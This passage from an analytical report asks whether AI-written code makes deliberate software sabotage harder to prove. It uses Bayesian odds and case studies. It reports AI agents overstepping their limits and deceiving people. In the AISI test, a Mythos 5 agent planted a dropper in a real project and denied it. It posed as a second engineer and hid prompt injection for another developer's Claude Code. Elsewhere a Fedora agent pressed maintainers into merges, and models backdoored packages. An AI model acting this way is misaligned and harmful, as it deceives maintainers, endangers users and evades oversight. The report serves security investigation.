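The rates are much lower in everyday AI-written code, where most tasks aren't chosen to tempt the programmer into a security mistake. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 files labeled as AI-written in public GitHub repositories. Of these files, 12.1% had at least one detectable weakness.

The rate was lower still in code from developers' real conversations with older GPT models. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports that scanners and manual inspection found 56 vulnerabilities in 2,315 snippets, so at most 2.4% of the snippets were vulnerable. Part of the difference is probably because snippets are shorter than files and have fewer places for a flaw, and the languages also differed.

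The rate of vulnerabilities per snippet or per file is a poor guide to how likely a whole application is to contain one. If each of 100 independent pieces of code had a 2.4% chance of containing a vulnerability, the chance that at least one did would be about 91%. Both findings are therefore compatible with nearly every AI-written application containing a vulnerability.

### Whether AI makes more mistakes than people

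People also make many honest mistakes, as the review of the University of Minnesota's kernel patches showed. Blaming a flaw on an AI tool is most convincing if AI tools make mistakes at a higher rate than people do, and the evidence on whether they do is conflicting.

*VibeGuard* cites the code-review company CodeRabbit, which found 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code as in human-written code. That figure includes issues unrelated to security.

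By contrast, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that commits by AI agents preceded later human bug fixes less often than chance would predict. It searched 180 million repositories for AI agents' commits and found, among others, more than 1.1 million by Copilot's agent and 850,000 by Claude Code. It then traced bug fixes back to earlier commits, much as the radar does.

The study suggests that this result may reflect the work agents are given, rather than agents writing more reliable code than people. Developers mainly give them bug fixes and maintenance work, which may carry less risk of a new bug. The measure also counts only fixes by humans, so it could miss cases like one described in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), in which Copilot introduced a command-injection risk into a networking tool called hysteria2 and helped remove it in a later commit. Most bugs are not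 vulnerabilities, so an agent could also cause fewer bugs overall but more security flaws.

*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined the security of pull requests that AI agents submitted without an explanation, and found that 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities in the project. A pull request that removes one vulnerability and adds another counts as no net change, and most of the agents frequently introduced and fixed the same type of weakness. A pull request's effect on security made no difference to whether maintainers accepted it, which suggests that they often did not notice the effect.

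All these comparisons require researchers to know which code humans wrote. AI-written and human-written lines often sit side by side in the same file, and many developers don't disclose using AI. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) warns that collections of supposedly human-written code, including one of 6,618 pull requests, may contain AI-written code. If they do, the two groups will look more alike than they are. Like the radar, these studies also count every flaw as a mistake, so any planted flaw in an AI-labeled pull request would raise the apparent rate of honest AI error.

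AI tools make security mistakes often enough that blaming them for a flaw is plausible in general. It is still uncertain whether they make more of these mistakes than programmers of ordinary skill, and the answer probably depends on the kind of flaw.

### The flaw in Intruder's honeypot

Pizzey's *AI Vibe Coding* describes how the security company Intruder had an AI write a honeypot, a decoy system that records how attackers try to break in. Staff briefly checked the code for security problems, then put the honeypot online, away from the company's sensitive systems.

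The honeypot stored some of its logs in folders named after each visitor's IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet. After a few weeks, the staff noticed a folder whose name was obviously not an IP address, and it contained part of an attack.

The AI's code took the visitor's address from a label attached to the request. This is normal when a trusted server sits in front of the program and fills in the label. But this code did not check where the label came from, so visitors could write anything in it. An attacker did, and the honeypot used the text as a folder name. The attacker gained some control over the program but did no major damage. Pizzey thinks the attack could have been much worse if the program had used the address for something else.

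Pizzey says Intruder's testers often find this mistake in other companies' software, and a comment in the AI's code explained what the code did. The reviewer still missed it, despite being an experienced penetration tester, someone who breaks into systems to find their weaknesses. Pizzey blames "automation complacency", the tendency to pay less attention when a machine usually gets things right. That is plausible, although the reviewer might also have missed the mistake in a brief review of a colleague's code.

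Intruder also ran two scanners, Semgrep and Gosec, and neither reported the problem. The code's safety depended on where the honeypot ran and which server, if any, was in front of it, and those details are hard to determine by scanning only the code.

In another case, Intruder asked Google's Gemini to write access rules for a cloud account. The rules worked, but would have allowed an ordinary user to take over the whole account. Gemini produced a safe version after four rounds of corrections, and only because Intruder's staff had spotted the problem and guided the model towards a solution.

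Nobody at Intruder had reason to suspect sabotage, since the company had requested the honeypot for its own use and published the mistake itself. If an outside contributor had submitted the same code to an open-source project, the flaw would have been just as easy to miss, and the explanation that an AI wrote it just as believable.

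## Whether more honest errors make sabotage harder to prove

Suppose an outside contributor submits a flaw like the one in Intruder's honeypot and says that an AI tool wrote it. The more often honest people submit such flaws, the less likely it is that this contributor planted it deliberately. How much less likely depends on what else the investigator knows.

### The odds that someone planted a flaw

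Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

*odds of intent after the evidence = odds of intent before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability. The odds before the evidence are the number of flaws of the same kind that people plant divided by the number they create by accident. Nobody has measured these quantities, so all the odds, ratios and probabilities in the examples below are illustrative.

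Suppose there is one planted flaw for every 1,000 honest ones of the same kind. An investigator learns that the contributor used a false identity and pressed for a quick release, and this evidence is 500 times more likely if the contributor planted the flaw than if it was an honest mistake. The odds that the flaw was planted are then 1/1,000 × 500 = 0.5, which is a probability of 33%. If AI tools triple the number of honest flaws and the number of planted ones doesn't change, the odds drop to 1/3,000 × 500 = 0.17, or a probability of 14%.

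Suppose the investigator finds a hidden payload like the one in xz, which is a million times more likely under sabotage than under honest error. The same tripling of honest errors lowers the probability of sabotage from 99.9% to 99.7%.

| Evidence of intent | Likelihood ratio | One planted flaw per 1,000 honest ones | One per 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Circumstantial | 500 | 33% | 14% |
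| Strong | 10,000 | 91% | 77% |
| Hidden payload | 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Extra honest errors can turn a probable case of sabotage into a doubtful one when there is some outside evidence, as in the middle rows of the table. They make no difference in the top row, where an investigator with nothing but the flaw would have no case in either column. This problem existed long before AI. Thomas and Francillon had already concluded in 2018 that deniable backdoors were technically indistinguishable from accidents.

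Even there, the loss is limited. To get back to 33%, the investigator needs a total ratio of 1,500 instead of 500. One more clue with a ratio of three would be enough, if such a clue exists.

Assuming a tripling is reasonable for some kinds of flaw. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) counted 13,419 cases of command injection in ChatGPT's Python code and 2,243 in the human code, a sixfold difference. Other kinds may increase little or not at all, so an investigator should use a rate for the particular kind of flaw. The project also matters, because if its contributors hardly use AI, more AI errors elsewhere should not change the odds much.

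### When a mistake no longer looks out of character

Investigators also ask whether the author was likely to make the mistake. AI tools weaken the argument that a skilled developer would not have made it, even if the total number of honest flaws stays the same.

Suppose skilled developers are responsible for 80% of planted flaws of some kind but only 8% of honest ones, because beginners make most of the honest ones. Evidence that a skilled developer introduced such a flaw then favors sabotage over honest error by a likelihood ratio of ten. If skilled developers start accepting such flaws from AI tools, and their share of the honest ones rises to 40%, the ratio falls to two.

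Adding this to the evidence with a ratio of 500 gives the following probabilities of sabotage:

| | Skill ratio of 10 | Skill ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One planted flaw per 1,000 honest ones | 83% | 50% |
| One per 3,000 | 63% | 25% |

In this example, the weaker inference from skill lowers the odds of sabotage more than the tripling of honest flaws does. Together they reduce the odds by a factor of 15, from five to one in favor of sabotage to three to one against.

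Experts do propose or accept code from AI tools that they probably would not have written themselves. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) describes a developer who asked Claude why Vendetect, a program that analyzes code repositories, was crashing. Claude blamed a complicated function and submitted an extensive fix. The reviewer had written that function months earlier and still found Claude's explanation plausible. The fix stopped the crash but left the program's output empty. This is only one anecdote, and the bug was not a security flaw, but an expert who had merged the fix would have had an honest explanation for a strange change.

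Some AI errors resemble deliberate acts. The blogger birdwatcher (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum article by the head of Carrington Labs, which makes risk models for lenders, who complains that newer models such as GPT-5 sometimes get code to run by removing safety checks or producing fake output in the right format. A person who deletes a safety check has presumably seen it, but someone whose AI tool deletes it may never have known it was there.

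An author's skill still counts as evidence of intent when the investigator can show that the author typed the code or read it closely. The investigator can then ask whether an expert would have overlooked the flaw.

### Persistence in the Fedora case

AI agents can also provide an innocent explanation for suspicious behavior. In May 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux distribution Fedora, found that an AI agent appeared to be operating unsupervised through a long-standing contributor's account. According to LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), the agent submitted a change to Fedora's installer that seemed unrelated to the bug it was supposed to fix. When a maintainer objected, the agent kept replying with justifications until the maintainer gave in and merged it.

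The installer's developers later reverted it, but according to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*, two related changes had already gone out in a release. The account's owner said someone had stolen his credentials. Williamson had doubts, because the owner's supposed replacement account was an hour old and the new messages did not sound like his earlier ones. Still, Williamson had seen nothing "outright malicious", and LWN called the motive a mystery.

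A few years earlier, someone who argued at length for a change that did not do what they said it did, then gave a dubious story about a stolen account, would have looked very much like a saboteur. An overconfident AI agent now explains the arguing about as well as sabotage does, but it explains the story less well, so an investigator should weigh the arguing and the story separately.

The security company grith, in *The Real Risk Isn't Rogue AI. It's Plausible AI*, compares the agent with Jia Tan and says it gained credibility in days instead of years. That exaggerates the speed, because Williamson traced the suspicious activity back to April 7, seven weeks before he raised the alarm. The account also had a genuine history since at least 2016, so whoever or whatever was using it had inherited much of its credibility. Grith also quotes Martin Kolman, one of the installer's maintainers, who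 found the agent's replies "a bit weird, but still plausible". That description would fit many honest contributors too, so it is weak evidence of anything.

### Several flaws from one contributor

Other flaws in a contributor's code may help to show whether a particular flaw was deliberate. Suppose one contributor in 1,000 is a saboteur, and an investigator finds three flaws in someone's work, each ten times likelier to come from a saboteur than from an honest person. The ratios can be multiplied only if the flaws are independent, meaning that, for honest people and saboteurs alike, submitting one flaw does not change the chance of submitting another. The combined ratio is then 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, which raises the probability that the contributor is a saboteur from one in 1,000 to about 50%.

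The assumption that flaws occur independently was always doubtful, because a programmer who misunderstands something tends to get it wrong repeatedly. A shared AI tool makes it much less plausible. The correct ratio for the second flaw is the probability that a saboteur who submitted the first would submit another, divided by the probability that an honest person who submitted the first would do so.

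Suppose the figure is 60% for saboteurs and 6% for honest people, which gives the ratio of ten. If an honest person uses a tool that keeps making the same mistake, their figure for each later flaw might be 50%, which lowers the ratio for that flaw to 1.2. The three flaws then have a combined ratio of 10 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 14.4. The probability of sabotage is only 1.4%, even though the investigator has found the same flaws.

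Some evidence suggests that AI tools repeat themselves in this way. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* found that Python code from ChatGPT and another model, Qwen, contained more flaws than the human code but the same number of distinct types, 45. The paper interprets this as a sign that models repeat the same kinds of mistake, and it found that some of these patterns were specific to one model. It did not track individual contributors, so its results don't show how often one person's second flaw would match the first.

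Honest errors by different people can also look coordinated if they used the same AI tool. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that AI coding services often invent names for software packages and repeat the same ones. Attackers can register one of these names and publish malware under it. If several contributors to a project added the same malicious package, an investigator might suspect a conspiracy, but the contributors may only have asked the same tool for help.

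An investigator can test a contributor's claim that an AI tool made the mistake by giving the tool the same task many times. The claim is credible if the tool makes the mistake in half of its attempts and much weaker if it never does in several hundred, although the tool's maker may have changed the model since the contributor used it.

Comparing the flaws with one another also helps. If a tool tends to make a particular mistake, similar flaws should appear wherever the same task comes up, whether or not they are useful to an attacker. Three technically unrelated flaws that all weaken the same login system are harder to attribute to such a tendency, so the investigator has more reason to treat them as separate pieces of evidence.

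### Hidden payloads that the submitter did not plant

The million-to-one ratio for a hidden payload assumes that honest people almost never submit one. *When AI Becomes the Suspect*, a second-hand account by Java Backend Technology, describes a dispute over a version of this assumption. An employee of a cryptocurrency company submitted code containing a digital wallet address, and the company's money went there. The employee denied adding the line and blamed AI. A security team led by Yu Xian thought an AI tool was unlikely to produce such a line, and said the evidence so far pointed to human sabotage.

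That seems right, because an invented address would hardly ever belong to someone waiting for the money. But the same account describes a programmer who asked ChatGPT to modify some code and got back a version that sent a private key to a phishing site. The malicious code came from a public repository, and whoever planted it was apparently not the programmer who ran it.

The calculation for a hidden payload therefore gives the probability that *somebody* planted it. If one in ten such payloads reached its project through a compromised tool that the submitter trusted, a 99.7% probability of sabotage would mean only about a 90% probability that the submitter was responsible.

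Writers disagree about how likely compromised tools are. *Architectures of Error* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that AI-generated vulnerabilities have no intent behind them unless someone has tampered with the model, for example by poisoning its training data so that it writes vulnerable code whatever the user asks. In *Secret agentic AI* (2026), Seemann imagines a hostile state using a shell company to offer a cheap coding service that plants backdoors in its customers' software. He suspects that the malicious part would be in the program around the model, because training is partly random.

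Randomness probably offers little protection, since companies reliably train models to behave in particular ways despite it. Seemann presents his scenario as speculation and gives no example of such a service. A tool can also act maliciously without a human saboteur. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to backdoor an open-source project during testing and used a fake second identity to vouch for itself.

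### Claims that AI makes sabotage more deniable

Several security companies say AI makes it harder to hold people responsible for code. In Palo Alto Networks' *Vibe check your vibe code* (2026), Joe Garcia, a product marketing manager, writes that AI brings "opaque models and plausible deniability". He cites a survey in which 92% of leaders had concerns about AI-generated code, but no case in which anyone escaped blame. Cantina's *The end of the AppSec black box* argues that code now has "two authors", so reviewers can no longer assume a change reflects one person's intent.

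These companies sell protection against the problem they describe. Cantina's argument is reasonable, and the calculations above support Garcia's conclusion under certain assumptions, but the claim that deniability has increased is still opinion. Testing it would require comparing how often people correctly identified planted flaws before and after AI tools became common, and no such comparison appears to exist.

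The calculations assume that only honest flaws become more common, but AI may also increase the number of planted ones. In 2025, Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem* predicted this. It quotes a post from the site Fastcode arguing that language models can now produce convincing fake identities and useful patches, like those that earned Jia Tan trust, for many projects at once.

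Readers of the article were skeptical. One said that maintainers could easily recognize AI-generated patches. Another argued that chatbots contradicted themselves from one answer to the next and would mostly waste maintainers' time. A third said that anyone with the budget for such a campaign could already hire people to do it. The first two objections look weaker now, given how long the Fedora agent kept going before anyone stopped it. The third is stronger, but AI could still make sabotage affordable for people who could not hire a team.

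If Techdirt is right, each suspicious flaw becomes easier to attribute to sabotage, because only the proportion of planted flaws matters:

*new odds = old odds × (growth in planted flaws ÷ growth in honest flaws)*

If planted and honest flaws both triple, the figure in the first example stays at 33%. If planted flaws increase tenfold and honest ones triple, it rises to 63%. An accused programmer's excuse would then be less convincing than before AI, though software would be much less safe. Techdirt's article and its critics offer arguments and anecdotes but no count of planted flaws.

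### Evidence that AI tools create

A programmer who asks an AI tool for a backdoor may leave a written request, whereas thinking one up alone leaves no record. This is probably the best argument that AI makes sabotage easier to prove. A saved request for a disguised weakness could have a likelihood ratio in the thousands, which would outweigh all the losses described above. An ordinary request followed by a flawed answer would count in the programmer's favor.

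However, the investigator has to be able to get the record. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attributed hundreds of malicious packages uploaded to RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, to internal OpenAI agents. They had to work from the packages themselves because they could not see the agents' reasoning. In the Fedora case, someone had disabled the agent's GitHub account, which made it hard to reconstruct everything it had done. A lone saboteur can also delete conversations or run a model on their own computer.

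A missing record of a programmer's conversations with the AI is only weak evidence of guilt. If 90% of saboteurs and 50% of honest programmers would be unable to produce that record, its absence multiplies the odds of sabotage by 1.8. This doesn't make up for a tripling of honest flaws, which would divide the odds that a given flaw is deliberate by three if the amount of sabotage stayed the same.

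### Fewer honest flaws through AI review

AI tools find flaws as well as create them, so honest errors may eventually become rarer. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) write in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* that language models can find vulnerabilities, produce patches and review code faster than any human team. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one AI system in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organizers had inserted into real software, as well as some unintentional ones.

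AI review would help an investigator only if it removed honest flaws at a higher rate than planted ones. Suppose honest flaws have tripled to 3,000 for each planted one, and AI review then removes 77% of them, leaving 690. If it also removes 77% of the planted flaws, the ratio doesn't change, and the probability in the first example stays at 14%. If it removes only half of the planted flaws, because saboteurs try to hide them, the probability rises to 27%.

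The contest cannot show which is more realistic. Its 77% detection rate applies to flaws that people inserted on purpose, and there is no matching rate for accidental flaws because nobody knows how many the software contained. The organizers also wanted to test the AI systems, whereas a saboteur would be trying to get a flaw past them.

AI review misses honest flaws too. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) describes how the Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to check the software in its Coldcard bitcoin wallets. The tools missed a critical vulnerability in how two or more components interacted, and attackers stole over $100 million. Scanners missed the flaw in Intruder's honeypot for a similar reason. If honest flaws of this sort often get through AI review, a flaw's survival is weak evidence that someone designed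 it to escape detection.

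## Cases in which malicious code came with AI authorship

Proving that someone planted a flaw does not show who did it, and there are more candidates when an AI tool wrote the code. The harmful intent behind a malicious line could have several sources:

- The person directing the tool may have asked for the line.
- Someone else may have written a text or a package that the tool relied on. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, that began with instructions in the title of a bug report. Cline had Claude Code read every new report automatically, so a stranger could get it to run commands.
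- Whoever trained the model, or altered it later, may have made it write harmful code.
- The model itself may have pursued a harmful aim that nobody gave it.
- Nobody may have meant any harm, if the line is a mistake that happens to be useful to an attacker.

A programmer who blames an AI tool usually means that nobody intended the harm. But the excuse would work just as well if an outsider had manipulated the tool or the tool's maker had tampered with it, as long as the programmer didn't know.

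### PromptMink and the commit of February 28

In April 2026, the security company ReversingLabs reported malicious code in openpaw-graveyard, an automated cryptocurrency trading program. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) traced it to a February 28 commit that named Anthropic's model Claude Opus as co-author.

The commit introduced the malicious code indirectly, by adding a dependency on @solana-launchpad/sdk, a package that offered cryptocurrency functions and was harmless on its own. That package depended on another, @validate-sdk/v2, which was presented as a tool for checking data but collected passwords and keys from the computer and sent them to the attackers, who could use them to get into people's cryptocurrency wallets.

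The attackers' behavior shows that the stealing was deliberate, and nobody has suggested otherwise. ReversingLabs had caught an earlier package under a different name, and npm removed it on October 7, 2025. The attackers published the same code as @validate-sdk/v2 that day, whereas an honest developer would have asked npm what was wrong. ReversingLabs calls the campaign PromptMink and counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions of them over seven months.

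The attackers had an AI tool write much of the malware too. They forgot to delete one of its replies, which included a question about whether to "also obfuscate the README a bit" (the README is the package's instructions). The word "also" suggests that someone had already asked the tool to disguise the code. Using AI left evidence against these attackers, but only because they were careless.

Pezo attributes PromptMink to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group known for fake job interviews. Like the group's earlier campaigns, PromptMink targeted cryptocurrency developers, used the hosting service Vercel and ran for months. Its operators also repeated the group's mistake of publishing readable copies of code they meant to hide. The Hacker News (2026) describes a related campaign, Contagious Trader, in which a harmless package also brings in a malicious one. Other criminals could share or copy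 any of these habits, but the combination makes the attribution plausible. The attribution covers only the people who wrote the packages and does not establish who chose to put one of them into openpaw-graveyard.

### Whether the trading project wanted the package

Pezo thinks the attackers misled Claude. They published many packages and boasted in each one's documentation of how well it did its job, which suggests to Pezo that they were targeting AI coding agents looking for a suitable package. The only other known user is a bot called Zora, which wrote in January 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that @solana-launchpad/sdk had a function it needed to create a cryptocurrency.

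Two users are too few to support Pezo's further claim that the packages fool AI agents more effectively than they fool people. Both users were also relatively easy to find, because one posted about its work and the other was in a public repository. A person who installed the package in a private project would have left no such trace.

Blockport's *Famous Chollima used Claude Opus to push PromptMink* says instead that the North Korean group itself used Claude to insert the package. If so, whoever was directing Claude wanted the malware, and the trading program was bait for its users. Blockport relies on ReversingLabs' research, which does not include this claim, so the claim may only be a careless summary. It is not absurd, though. According to The Hacker News, the same group has invented several companies with convincing online profiles, and registered one in Florida, to get job applicants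 to run malicious code.

Other accounts treat Claude as the one who acted. OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the model added the malicious package as a dependency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* says only that Claude "reportedly" co-authored the commit. As in the Snowflake case, the co-author line does not answer the important question, which here is whether Claude found the package or a user told Claude to install it.

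The conversation that produced the commit would probably settle this. If the user asked for a way to launch a cryptocurrency and Claude chose the package after a search, the attackers misled Claude. If the user named the package, investigators would need to ask where the user had heard of it, since an honest user could also have believed the package's documentation.

Without the conversation, investigators would have to look at the project's publisher, Purple Squirrel Media. They could check whether the company existed before the campaign, whether it lost money of its own, and how quickly it removed the package after ReversingLabs' report. They could also give Claude the same task again, but the packages available to it have changed since February.

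The attackers began using a new form of the malware on February 28, the day of the commit. The timing may be a sign of coordination, but they were publishing more than one version a day on average, so a coincidence would not be surprising.

The operators could also plausibly say they had no warning. OSV's *MAL-2026-5495* (2026), a public advisory about @solana-launchpad/sdk, is dated June 10, more than three months after the commit. ReversingLabs had been detecting the package behind the SDK since October, so a scan of the full dependency chain might have caught the problem, but failing to run one would be careless at worst.

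The attackers more likely misled Claude or its user, because the campaign relied on strangers adopting the packages and Pezo treats the trading project as one of those strangers. But the commit would look the same if the operators had been involved.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive clients

In PromptMink, the harmful code came from outside the model. The security company CrowdStrike studied DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in January 2025, and raised the possibility that a model's training could make it write worse code for some people than for others.

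CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security. Before each task, the researchers told each model whom it was working for, such as a cybersecurity company in Taiwan. The client's identity did not change what the code had to do. The researchers used 121 versions of this introduction, including one that named no client, and sent each pairing of task and introduction five times, for 30,250 requests to each model.

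Another language model rated each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Compared with a person's ratings of 85 randomly chosen answers, the model's judgments of which code was vulnerable were 91% accurate.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt named no client, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

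Each of these rates comes from only 250 answers. If the answers were independent, a gap as large as the one for Tibet would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 introductions compared with the neutral one, chance alone would produce three or four such gaps. The pattern is more convincing than any single figure, because the effect was strongest for subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. CrowdStrike also saw the effect, often more strongly, in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

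In a follow-up, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. It built one with a signup form, a password database and an administrator's page, but no working login check, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe vulnerabilities every time. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

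### Explanations that need no saboteur

CrowdStrike says it does not have enough information to explain the result, and considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Its preferred explanation is a side effect of training the model to comply with Chinese regulations, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". That training could have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and the association might then have affected its code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model on one narrow subject makes it behave badly in others.

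Press coverage made the flaws sound more deliberate. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* says the numbers show how far the model is "designed to suppress politically sensitive inputs". That description fits the model's refusals better than the security flaws in its code. DeepSeek-R1 declined 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the answer in detail. DeepSeek may well have trained the model to refuse without intending to affect its code's security.

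Some of the flaws would also work poorly as sabotage. One program for a Tibetan financial institution contained hard-coded secrets, which an attacker might find useful, but it was not valid code in the language the user had requested. A saboteur would want the client to install the program. A website with no login check is open to everyone, so it would not suit a government that wants private access. Britain's NCSC reasoned similarly about Huawei's defects. None of this rules out intent at DeepSeek, but the company's training data and instructions would be much better evidence of it than the code.

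Even if someone had intended the effect, it would be nearly impossible to demonstrate from one flaw. Suppose that mentioning Tibet adds flaws and never prevents any. Then the mention caused about 30% of the flawed answers for the Tibetan client, and the model would have produced the other 70% anyway. A programmer who submitted a flawed answer could honestly blame the tool, and nobody could tell whether the mention had caused the flaw. CrowdStrike detected the difference only because it could compare hundreds of answers to the same tasks, with and without the mention of Tibet.

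### The myNetwork pull request

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that an AI agent tries to break into. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that during these tests some agents took "unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in myNetwork, a real open-source program for scanning networks. The agent was running Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic sells only to selected customers for cybersecurity work.

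AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. None of the agents tried to break out of its test environment. AISI reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
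|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

These figures make Mythos 5 look much worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but The Hacker News warns that AISI did not establish that it tested the two under the same conditions. The actions were also not independent, since most belonged to one agent's campaign. That agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

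The agent chose myNetwork by mistake. While searching the internet for anything related to the exercise, it found a repository whose name matched a keyword, and then a developer whose email address seemed to match a record inside the test network. It planned to backdoor the developer's software and wait for an automatic update to bring the backdoor into the simulated network. Neither the developer nor the software had any connection to AISI.

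The pull request combined a working bug fix with a dropper, a small program that installs malware. If the maintainer had accepted it, the dropper would have compromised anyone developing myNetwork and, after the next release, anyone who downloaded the installer.

### Demir's doubts and the test that resolved them

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the dropper while looking for open-source projects to improve his résumé, and he posted a warning. Carrier Management (2026), which carries a Reuters interview with him, reports that two users then argued in detail that he was wrong. The agent was running both accounts, the one that had submitted the pull request and another that claimed to belong to Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany.

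Early in the argument, the agent said that nothing in the pull request downloaded or executed anything. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent later claimed it had accidentally left the malicious code behind after private testing. This contradicted its earlier account, because the agent now admitted that the malicious code was there and denied only that it had meant to submit it.

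The agent's behavior also contradicted the excuse. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* says the agent claimed to have fixed the mistake while replacing the malicious code with a new version. The Hacker News reports three versions in all. Someone who had left test code in by accident wouldn't replace it with more malware when told about it.

The second account was meant to make the innocent story more credible. According to AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning, reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own denial so that the endorsement would look independent. "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" had put similar pressure on the maintainer of xz, though over several months.

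Two apparently knowledgeable people disagreed with Demir's reading of the code, and he told Reuters that their replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion and ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do little damage. The test confirmed his suspicion. The agent briefly gained access to the sandbox during the test, according to AISI's summary. The maintainer agreed that the code was malicious and closed the pull request "for security reasons".

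Running the code settled the dispute because the dispute was about what the code did. A program that installs malware is harmful whatever anyone argues, and anyone with a sandbox could repeat the test.

The agent did not use AI authorship as an excuse. It posed as two people, and Demir thought he was dealing with a human because "it was clearly lying to me". He learned that it was an AI only when AISI contacted him. If the agent had admitted to being an AI, its claim of an accident might have been more believable, since AI agents do leave odd things in code.

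The agent also tried to use another developer's AI tool against its owner. SC Media reports that the agent filed a bug report on a second project by the same developer, with hidden instructions for the developer's copy of Claude Code. If this had worked, the harmful change could have appeared under the developer's name, with Claude as co-author. An investigator looking only at the commit might have wrongly blamed the developer or an honest mistake.

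### What the Mythos agent believed

The agent clearly meant to take over a computer, but it is much less clear that it meant to harm real people, because it may have thought they were part of the exercise. iTnews quotes reasoning in which the agent judged it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it still appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. AISI describes the evidence as mixed and says it can't be certain when, or how fully, the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

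Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the deception mainly to persistence with a hard task. In some runs, incorrect instructions had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions, so the error only partly explains the behavior. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it admits that it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner as models became more capable. AISI was careless, but nothing suggests that anyone there wanted the attack. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents set up this way attacked real targets.

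A similar problem in one of Anthropic's own tests caused more damage. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628*, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI while pursuing a fictional target. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems.

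Anthropic found two recurring faults in such incidents. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. On this account, Claude discounted some evidence that its targets were real, which resembles willful blindness. To find willful blindness, a court would ask whether a person had consciously avoided the truth, and it is uncertain whether that question makes sense for a model.

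Anthropic at first relied heavily on Claude's written reasoning as evidence of its intent, a kind of evidence that human saboteurs rarely leave. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the company later regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said about them. For its second analysis, Anthropic reran parts of the transcripts to see what else the model might have done, and it examined the model's internal activity. Investigators can't rerun a human suspect, so a model's intent may eventually be easier to study than a person's, but only for someone with access to the model and its records.

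### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated internet

AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with no access to a real network, using other AI models to simulate the results of all its actions. Gooding explains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the challenges were hard, that earlier attempts at them had failed, and that internet access appeared to be available by chance.

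Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not address internet use. It invented identities and wrote malicious contributions, sometimes after submitting honest work to build trust. When the instructions prohibited internet use, it attacked in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

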